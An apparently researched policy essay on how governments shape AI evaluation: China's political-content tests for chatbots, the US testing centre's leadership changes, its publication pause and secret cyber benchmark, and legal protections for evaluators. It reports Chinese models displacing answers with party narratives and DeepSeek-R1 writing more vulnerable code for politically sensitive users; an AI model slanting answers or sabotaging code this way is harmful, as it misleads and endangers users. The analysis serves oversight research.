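In April 2026, CEIAS tested whether China's content rules affect answers about other countries. It asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects from cuisine to political opposition. Anthropic's Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much material about China had displaced material about the country in question. When CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, it soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Kimi did something similar in about a third of its answers on sensitive subjects, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter.

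On the ten most affected subjects, material about China substantially displaced the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. The rate varied widely by model; in Mandarin, it was 83% for Kimi and roughly 14% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. All four developers work under the same national rules, so each company's training choices must also matter a great deal.

The experiment has some weaknesses. CEIAS asked each model each question only once in each language, and it used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, which may add their own instructions. But *R1dacted*, an earlier study that CEIAS describes, found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 that researchers ran themselves.

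There is less evidence about refusals of harmless questions. CEIAS suspects that models can stay under the 5% limit and still refuse innocent questions that come close to a sensitive subject, because the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. Its results on Taiwan come closest to testing this. Of 160 answers about Taiwan, 81% showed significant censorship, and even questions about food could trigger it. When CEIAS asked Qwen about Taiwan's "national cuisine", the model began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A grader who counts only refusals would record that as an answer, so it would not count towards the 5%.

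Political training may also affect a model's technical work. CEIAS reports that researchers at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, found insecure code in about 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programming answers. When they added politically sensitive context, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities rose by up to 50%. If other models behave the same way, evaluators who test coding or cyber skills with politically neutral prompts could miss faults that some users would encounter.

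Training a new model on a Chinese model's outputs doesn't always pass on the censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Albergotti's conclusion that other guardrails are just as easy to remove may be right, but the study is weak evidence for it because CTGT examined only one pair of models and did not test their general safety refusals.

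### The separate work on catastrophic risk

TC260-003 contained one passage on catastrophic risk. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It had no test questions or pass mark, so it probably had little effect. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

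These subjects now appear mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre first published in 2024. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the Cyberspace Administration guided the project but that the framework is not binding. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including political content, job losses and defects that spread through open-source models.

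It also warns that extremists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Among other remedies, it proposes keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To prevent loss of control, it calls for humans to keep the final decision and for "circuit breakers" that can stop a system in an emergency. These proposals are reasonable, but developers would need tests to find out whether they work. The framework recommends establishing a safety assessment system but does not provide one.

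Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn the framework into technical standards fairly quickly. So far, most of the resulting work deals with more ordinary problems. At the first meeting of TC260's working group on AI safety, in March 2026, participant Zhou Bowen urged the group to anticipate frontier risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists TC260's six priorities for the year, which include AI agents, guardrails, personal data and chatbots that imitate people. None of the six is specific to frontier models. A later report on agents proposed eight more standards. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report concentrates on problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

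Government testing has a similar emphasis. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers). Outside government, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a public monitor of frontier risks. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

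China has no obvious equivalent of UK AISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares with the British and American institutes. But Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. Its job would be to represent China and its allies abroad, which is different from testing models.

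Authority within China is also fragmented. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army among the bodies involved, and finds a serious lack of specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. It describes American authority as fragmented too.

The government's interest in catastrophic risk seems to be growing. In September, Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in *AI Safety in China* that the regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology. TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework the same month, ahead of a planned meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The timing suggests diplomacy may have been one motive, but Sheehan and Singer thought version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, partly because the first version had led to Chinese standards.

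### How separate are the two kinds of testing?

China's rules on political content and dangerous capabilities are now largely separate. A Chinese company must test its chatbot's political content before a public launch, but the pre-release test does not require it to check whether the model can help make a weapon. A foreign government can therefore learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk from a pass under GB/T 45654-2025. Zhou has called for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results, which would require China to offer results from a different test.

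The institutions are much less separate. The Cyberspace Administration oversees the content exam and guided the framework, TC260 produced both, and Alibaba and Huawei contributed to both. Some of the people are also the same. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who praised Framework 2.0 for bringing existential risks into policy, is one of the drafters of TC260-003. If party leaders wanted to soften a finding about a national champion's model, they would not have to go through an independent evaluator.

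A draft standard for grading AI applications could bring the subjects closer together again. It has five risk levels, and an application's overall level is the highest rating that applies to it, according to China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification*. This avoids the problem in the weapons example, because good results elsewhere can't cancel out a severe danger. But the draft covers information and "cognition" as well as computer systems and the physical world. An overall grade of "major" could therefore mean that an application threatens a power station or that it spreads unwelcome opinions, and a reader would need the separate ratings to tell which.

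### A standard that follows the party

The Communist Party has governed China since 1949, so the country's content standards change with party policy rather than with elections, often without any change to the published text. The 31 risks and the pass marks for answers and refusals stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, but companies have to update their keywords weekly and their questions monthly. The standard also requires them to employ monitoring staff, whose duties include keeping up with national policy. If the party expelled a senior official, a company could add the name to its keyword library within a week, and a chatbot that was previously acceptable might then fail.

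Political changes are easier to follow in the United States, because a president has to publish an order or an agency has to issue a memo. A researcher comparing the two Chinese standards would see almost none of China's political changes, since the keywords and questions that reflect them are secret.

Policy on catastrophic risk has changed under the same leadership too. The warning about self-copying AI and biological weapons appeared in the 2024 release standard but not in the 2025 one. A few months later, the non-binding framework gained a fuller discussion of weapons and loss of control. Sheehan and Singer think the party still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks. If that balance shifts, the party could make weapons tests compulsory, and later drop them just as easily, without waiting for an election.

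## Appointments, money and publication as means of control

American policy can also change without an election. During 2026, under the same president, the US centre lost two directors within three months and was ordered to stop publishing its assessments. An intelligence agency also gained the final say on which models have dangerous cyber skills. As far as outsiders know, nobody rewrote any test questions. Some of these events are documented in signed letters and official statements, but others are known only from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

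### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, and dropped him four days later. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he was dropped because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to allow unrestricted use of its models.

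The Commerce Department gave a blander account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had started the job. The department gave no reason for its decision, so the accounts don't conflict on that point.

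A government could reasonably object to a director who would have to judge a recent employer's products, but that objection would apply to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who also used to work at OpenAI, remained the centre's head of AI safety. Burns could also have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic's models. If the Post's account is right, the White House was probably acting on its quarrel with one company, and so failed to treat companies neutrally. The centre's staff may also have concluded that they could lose their jobs over links to a company that was out of favour.

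The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. The department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, gives none either. In his August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men. In Fall's case, that is a stronger claim than the Daily Signal or MeriTalk made.

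Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting director since then, and ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head. Raman already runs a large agency, so he probably has less time than a full-time director would to argue with the White House over a report.

### The budget

Published figures for the centre's budget differ. The $10 million in the ABC News story matches the centre's annual appropriation from Congress. Transformer's figure of about $15 million also includes this year's share of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, so a third of this year's money is temporary.

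The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. At $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times the American appropriation and 5.7 times the total with the loan. That is why one outlet puts American funding at "about one-eighth" of Britain's, while the other puts British funding at "almost six times" America's. Transformer adds that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The funding gap is larger than the staffing gap on either count, so the British institute also has considerably more money per person.

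A small budget can affect results without anyone giving an order, because an evaluator that can't afford thorough testing will tend to underestimate what models can do. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, suggests that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models.

There is no public evidence that the Trump administration has used the budget to influence a finding, and Congress shares responsibility for the budget. When members of the House Science Committee tried to authorise more money this summer, a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Money is therefore the weakest example here of control by an administration, though a centre with so little funding has good reason to please anyone who might provide more.

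### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order on AI (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The centre was expected to go on testing models internally. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department had removed details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

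The officials were reportedly concerned that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. An attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and where its safeguards fail. If the centre found a working jailbreak in a popular model, publishing the method before the company had fixed the problem would be reckless.

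That is a good argument for leaving out technical details or delaying a report, but a weaker one for withholding the main conclusions. British ministers had already quoted UK AISI's finding about Mythos's cyber skills in their April letter to businesses, warning potential victims without telling attackers how to use the model.

Members of both parties objected to the pause. Within weeks, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In his letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) accepted that advanced models pose security risks and praised the National Security Agency's (NSA) expertise. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let the centre work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the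 extent possible". In August, Khanna, a Democrat, asked why officials had blocked the reports.

### What actually stopped

The centre did not stop publishing altogether, so the ABC News statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The centre had released three assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and May 2026, covering DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported order, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out six days later. By early December, NIST's publication list also included an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, and new draft guidance on measuring uplift and responding to incidents.

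The only assessment of an American model on that list was done jointly with the British institute during the Biden years, so none dates from Trump's second term. The June order may have prevented the first stand-alone report on an American model, but there was no series of public reports for it to end. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so it was evidently keeping most of its results private before the order.

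Most likely, the instruction was aimed mainly at American models, or officials soon made an exception for Chinese ones. It is less likely that the pause simply expired, because the GLM-5.2 report came out before the government had finished the testing framework that the executive order required. Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact scope is uncertain.

The reported order also doesn't explain why the score for Chinese Communist Party narratives disappeared, because the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published more than a month earlier, already lacked it.

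When the government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June, the company announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported. That summary may well be accurate, but because of the centre's silence on American models, the public heard the government's finding from the company that benefited from it, with no report to check it against.

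### Is it biased to publish only on foreign models?

An evaluator whose measurements are accurate and unbiased can still bias the public record by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious flaw in three of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public will learn of three flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones.

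The centre's record is less one-sided than that, because its reports use American models for comparison. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which show that the American models are the more capable attackers. It also compares the models' safeguards. But a comparison chart can't replace a report on an American model, which might describe a weakness the company hadn't fixed.

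Just Security defends publishing more on Chinese models, arguing that government reports fill a gap because American developers already publish extensive documentation of their own models and Chinese developers don't. It also points out that until this year UK AISI's publications had covered only American systems, an imbalance in the other direction. There is also a practical argument, since anyone can download and test a model with public weights, while the centre needs companies' cooperation to test their private models and might lose it by publishing an embarrassing result.

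These are good reasons to publish on Chinese models, but they don't justify publishing nothing about American ones. An independent evaluator is supposed to check companies' own documentation. If public weights are the reason for publishing, the same rule should cover American models with public weights.

Politicians can also use a one-sided record for promotion. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, Lutnick shared the September 2025 results on social media, thanked Trump for the AI Action Plan and encouraged friendly nations to adopt American AI. The results would be harder to use this way if the centre also published its criticisms of American products.

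The practice, then, favours American companies but not necessarily either party, and a Democratic administration might find it just as convenient. Chinese models do not always get prompt treatment either. According to the Just Security essay, the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders were indecisive. Delay alone therefore does not prove a plan to protect anyone.

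### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order behind the June pause, which set up a separate system for judging the cyber skills of advanced models. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) lists the main provisions. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with other agencies, must develop a classified benchmarking process and decide the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The order creates no licence or compulsory approval, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

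The director of the NSA helps to write the standard for assessing models and makes the final decision on whether a model meets the threshold. Budd's letter notes that the director also decides when the government may share assessments with developers and researchers.

This matters most for borderline models. A director who wanted fewer models on the list could argue for a higher threshold or interpret a doubtful result generously, and outsiders could not tell whether either had happened. Honest errors would be hard to spot too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the system can catch them, and proposes using outside assessors.

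Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Both kinds of oversight would be possible without the NSA publishing its test questions.

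The NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks, but it may also have an interest in the products it judges. According to Mitchell, Axios reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order had assigned a new group to do work the US centre was already doing. The order doesn't abolish the centre's tests, but it means that even a good one need not affect the official verdict.

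### A decision the evaluator hardly influenced

The government's treatment of Anthropic in June, described in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) signed by five Democrats, illustrates the problem. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a security concern that it didn't disclose. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

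Officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak. The senators asked how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a danger serious enough to justify restrictions, and which agencies evaluate the risk and make the decision.

According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the results apparently had little influence on a decision that depended largely on rival officials, advisers and business leaders competing for the president's attention. If that account is right, nobody needed to tamper with the centre's findings, because the decision-makers could ignore them.

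### The unpublished framework

The voluntary testing framework required by order 14409 is also secret. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised it in August but had not released it. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

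The government can publish its evaluation framework even if the benchmark it uses is classified. The framework could explain how a company can challenge a decision and whether all developers get the same deadlines. Unless these rules are public, neither a company's rivals nor a future administration's critics can tell whether the government made an exception for a favoured firm. The next administration could also change the framework without the public noticing.

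### Reporting to the White House

The centre still belongs to the Commerce Department, but White House officials seem to have a growing say in running it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report by The Information from October. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns was hired and removed. A White House official said that three of the centre's senior officials would now move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

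The informal reporting that two anonymous former officials described to the Associated Press in November may be part of the same plan or separate from it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The June episode supports the case for the move, because a centre with direct access to the president's advisers might have explained to them how serious the jailbreak was.

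UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judges that the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. This access to political leaders evidently hasn't stopped it from finding and reporting flaws. But it also has a much larger budget than the American body, and the British government publicly announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office.

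An informal arrangement has fewer safeguards. If no document states who may see a draft report or ask for changes, staff can't easily cite a rule to refuse a request, and Congress can't easily find out who made the request. The promised benefits are also uncertain, since the centre's appropriation was still $10 million when the Associated Press reported the arrangement. Closer ties could be worth having if the White House put them in writing and left the centre in charge of its findings, but there is no sign that it has done either.

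### What is on the record

The table separates facts with a public record from those that depend on unnamed sources or remain secret.

| Event | On the record | Anonymous or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's removal | The Commerce Department chose Fall instead | That the White House objected to Burns's past work at Anthropic |
| Fall's departure | The department confirmed it and named Raman acting director | The reason |
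| Publication pause | Letters from Budd and Khanna, and NIST's list of later assessments | The wording and scope of the instruction |
| Order 14409 | The text of the order | The benchmark and the threshold, which are classified |
| Testing framework | The government has declined to release key documents | What the framework says |
| White House control | No published order or agreement | Co-management, the planned transfer of three officials and informal reporting |

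None of these sources shows that anyone has altered a test result, though critics reasonably fear that officials could alter or mute findings. For Chinese models, UK AISI's similar results make large-scale tampering unlikely. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for American models, because the American centre doesn't publish separate reports on them. But UK AISI tests many of the same models, and companies publish some of its findings, so a serious flaw that the American centre kept quiet about might still become public in Britain.

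## Legal and organisational protection for evaluators

When officials told the US centre to pause its public reports in 2026, they probably broke no law, because Congress has never passed one to protect the centre's findings. Some older technical bodies that count jobs, forecast deficits and investigate plane crashes do have legal protection. Politicians have often disliked their findings, and the resulting disputes are good evidence about what a law for AI evaluators should contain.

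### Official statistics

American statistical agencies follow Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, which the White House budget office issued in 2014. It requires them to publish relevant figures on time, be accurate and objective, and keep people's answers confidential. Congress wrote those duties into law in 2018. The rules protect how the agencies produce and release their figures, but not the people who run them.

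On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its May and June figures by a total of 258,000. President Trump said the numbers were rigged, offered no evidence, and fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. She was partway through a four-year term, but the law lets a president remove the commissioner at any time.

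The bureau kept publishing bad news, and its next report showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and a net loss in June. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, explained that the commissioner has no part in collecting the numbers. The bureau also announces its release dates far in advance, so people would notice a missing jobs report. The US centre has no such calendar, and few people would notice if it never published an assessment.

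Britain went further in the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, which put official statistics under a board that answers to Parliament rather than ministers. Its chair can publicly rebuke politicians, as David Norgrove did in 2017 when Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, repeated the claim that leaving the European Union would give Britain back control of £350 million a week.

Independence didn't keep the statistics office's figures accurate. By 2023 so few people were answering the labour force survey that the office suspended some of its unemployment estimates, and no minister had caused the problem. An AI evaluator protected from political interference could likewise run outdated tests for years, so it would still need outsiders to check its methods.

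### Fiscal forecasters

Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 so that it wouldn't have to rely on the president's estimates. In 2017 the office estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade. Some House Republicans then proposed abolishing the unit that makes such estimates, but a large majority of the House, including many Republicans, voted against doing so.

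In 2025, Senate Republicans used a subtler method to get a more favourable estimate without needing to pressure the forecasters. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that their version of Trump's tax bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years, much of it from extending tax cuts that were due to expire. The senators had the office compare the bill with a baseline in which those cuts continued anyway. On that baseline, the same bill reduced deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The office published both figures, so readers could see how much the change of baseline mattered.

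A 2011 law gives Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility complete discretion over how it does its job, but the office may consider only the government's actual policies, not alternatives. In September 2022, the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the office. It had sent him a draft and offered to update it, but he didn't take up the offer. Government borrowing costs jumped, partly because investors couldn't see official figures.

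The 2011 law protected the independence of the UK Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts but let the chancellor decide when to request them. Parliament changed this in 2024, and the office must now produce a forecast if a government announces very large tax or spending measures without requesting one. An AI evaluator could have a similar power to test a powerful model when a company releases it, even if no minister has requested a test.

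### Accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board is probably the agency most like an AI evaluator. It investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't force an airline or a regulator to adopt them. The law requires it to publish its reports. The law also bars the use of those reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to be guarded with investigators.

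As with the jobs figures, the president could remove an official more easily than he could change a finding after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. The day after the collision, Trump suggested that diversity hiring was to blame. He later fired Alvin Brown, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, although the law allowed removal only for cause. A year after the collision, the board put the main blame on the Federal Aviation Administration, which had placed a helicopter route too close to the path of landing aircraft.

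Legal protection for investigators doesn't require a separate institution. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the transport ministry, but international aviation rules, which Britain has adopted in its own regulations, require that investigators control their own inquiries and publish a final report, within a year if possible. The rules also state that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

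### Civil servants and contractors

Most technical staff aren't covered by a law specific to their agency, so they depend on the general rules for government employees. In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires open competition for civil service jobs and a code of honesty, objectivity and impartiality. A minister who told a UK AISI tester to change a score would be asking the tester to breach that code. But the Act doesn't guarantee anyone's post. Kwasi Kwarteng removed the Treasury's most senior official, Tom Scholar, within days of becoming chancellor. The code also doesn't let officials publish a report that ministers want to keep private.

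American civil servants have traditionally had stronger protection against dismissal, but the Trump administration is weakening it. In February 2026 it completed the rule for Schedule Policy/Career, a category for jobs that influence policy, and estimated that about 50,000 positions would move into it. People in those jobs lose the right to challenge their dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board. The rule forbids political loyalty tests but leaves much of the enforcement to the agencies. Employees who can still appeal also have reason to worry, because the Supreme Court allowed Trump to dismiss members of that board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The category might cover a senior evaluator who recommends a threshold, though it seems unlikely to cover a chemist who marks test answers.

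A government can also put its experts outside the civil service. Universities and nonprofits run dozens of federally funded research and development centres under long contracts with government departments. Federal rules require these centres to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, and limit their work for other customers. A president can't fire their scientists, but a department can let a contract lapse. In April 2025, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several such centres, warned that its funding to run the world's main catalogue of software flaws would end the next day. The government extended the contract at the last moment. There is no sign that anyone wanted to punish MITRE, and the episode is more worrying because inattention alone nearly stopped the work.

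### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress protected independent agencies by letting presidents dismiss their leaders only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection for most of these agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, allowed Congress to forbid such dismissals, but the Supreme Court voted six to three to overrule what was left of it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who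 must therefore be able to remove them.

Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties". The commission writes binding rules, decides cases and takes companies to court, so he thought the case was easy. He left several harder cases undecided, including specialist courts and bodies with no executive power. He also allowed for a possible exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. On the same day, the court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, could stay in office during the litigation, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

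### What Congress can still protect

An AI evaluator that tests models by agreement with developers and reports the results doesn't write rules, judge cases or sue anyone. Its lawyers could therefore argue that it has no executive power, so Congress may protect its director from dismissal. Chief Justice Roberts supported this argument somewhat by citing an older case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But that case described investigative and informative powers as aids to Congress, whereas the US centre belongs to the Commerce Department and advises the president's officials, so a court might well reject the argument.

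Congress would have a stronger legal basis for setting up an evaluator of its own. Roberts wrote that if Congress wants independent agencies "to assist it with its functions, it may do so", which describes the Congressional Budget Office. Such an evaluator would be safe from the president, but a new congressional majority could still close it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members of Congress on scientific questions since the early 1970s, closed after a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995.

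Congress might also be able to protect a centre's director from removal, depending on the director's rank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling didn't settle whether Congress can limit the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The court has twice allowed such limits for certain inferior officers appointed by the head of a department. A centre director appointed by the commerce secretary could fall into this group. Those precedents may not last, however, because the reasoning in *Slaughter* seems to conflict with them. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asks what that reasoning will mean for inferior officers and civil servants.

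Procedural rules look safer than any of these. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court has never questioned general rules for how agencies do their work. It suggests that Congress could require Senate confirmation for more posts, or require a minimum number of board members to be present before a commission acts. By the same reasoning, Congress could order an evaluator to publish a summary of every completed test by a deadline, or tell named committees why it hasn't. The president could still fire the director, but the duty to publish would pass to the next one.

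Congress could also require notice of a dismissal, but experience with such rules is discouraging. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

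### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the main bill on the US centre, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026. One of his four co-sponsors, Valerie Foushee, is a Democrat (U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)). A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

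The bill's main achievement would be to establish the centre in law, so that a president could no longer abolish it by press release. The centre's subjects would include cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the committee added trends in autonomous AI research and development, which touches on loss of control. The centre would also have to evaluate systems from the United States as well as from foreign adversaries, so an administration that tested only Chinese models would have trouble claiming to follow the law. However, the centre would define which systems the law covers in coordination with the White House science office and intelligence officials, so the administration would keep much influence over its scope.

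The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The director would need suitable experience, but the bill requires no Senate confirmation, sets no fixed term and doesn't restrict dismissal. The White House could therefore repeat what it reportedly did to Collin Burns. A fixed term would help a little by making an early dismissal conspicuous, but McEntarfer's dismissal during her four-year term shows that it does little to stop a determined president.

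Under this bill, the director "may" release an evaluation when the director thinks it appropriate, but would not have to. This is slightly better than a law that doesn't mention publication, since the choice would formally belong to the director and not to the White House. But the secretary could dismiss the director at will, so the director would be unlikely to publish against orders, and the 2026 pause would have been lawful.

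The bill would require publications to go through NIST's internal review, as far as the director considered it practicable. Scientific review catches mistakes, and staff could cite the procedure if an official outside NIST demanded changes to a draft. But the bill doesn't forbid such demands or set a deadline for the review. Reviewers could delay an awkward report for months, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they were being careful or obstructive.

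The clause on company data is the most likely to cause trouble. The centre couldn't publish information that a company had provided unless the company agreed, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The second restriction is sensible for a voluntary system, because companies will be more open with testers who can't pass the evidence to a regulator. The rule that keeps accident reports out of lawsuits has a similar purpose. However, the restriction might leave a regulator unable to act on the best evidence of a danger.

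The consent rule is harder to defend, because the bill doesn't say whether it covers the centre's own test results. Suppose OpenAI gives the centre a private model and the centre finds a serious flaw. If the finding counts as information OpenAI provided, OpenAI could veto its publication. A Chinese company whose weights are already public would have no veto, since the centre can download the model without asking. The law would then reinforce the centre's habit of publishing mainly about Chinese models. A sentence limiting the rule to trade secrets and security details would fix this.

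The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid experts. The secretary, rather than the director, would appoint those experts, outside the usual civil service hiring rules. That would speed up recruitment but also give a political appointee a direct say over the most important technical staff.

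The whole section would expire five years after becoming law. If it were enacted at the end of 2026, it would cover the change of president in January 2029 and lapse late in 2031, during the following term. Whoever governed then could end the centre's legal basis by doing nothing. An expiry date makes less sense for the centre, which the bill expressly denies any regulatory power, than for a regulator whose powers might prove excessive.

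A useful provision that has attracted less attention would give the director a place in White House discussions on AI policy and allow them to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This might have helped in June 2026, when the centre's tests apparently had little influence on the decision about Anthropic's models.

Transformer judged that putting the centre into law would help insulate it from political influence. It seems that this would protect the centre's existence and its list of subjects, but not its director or reports.

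### Where the bills stand

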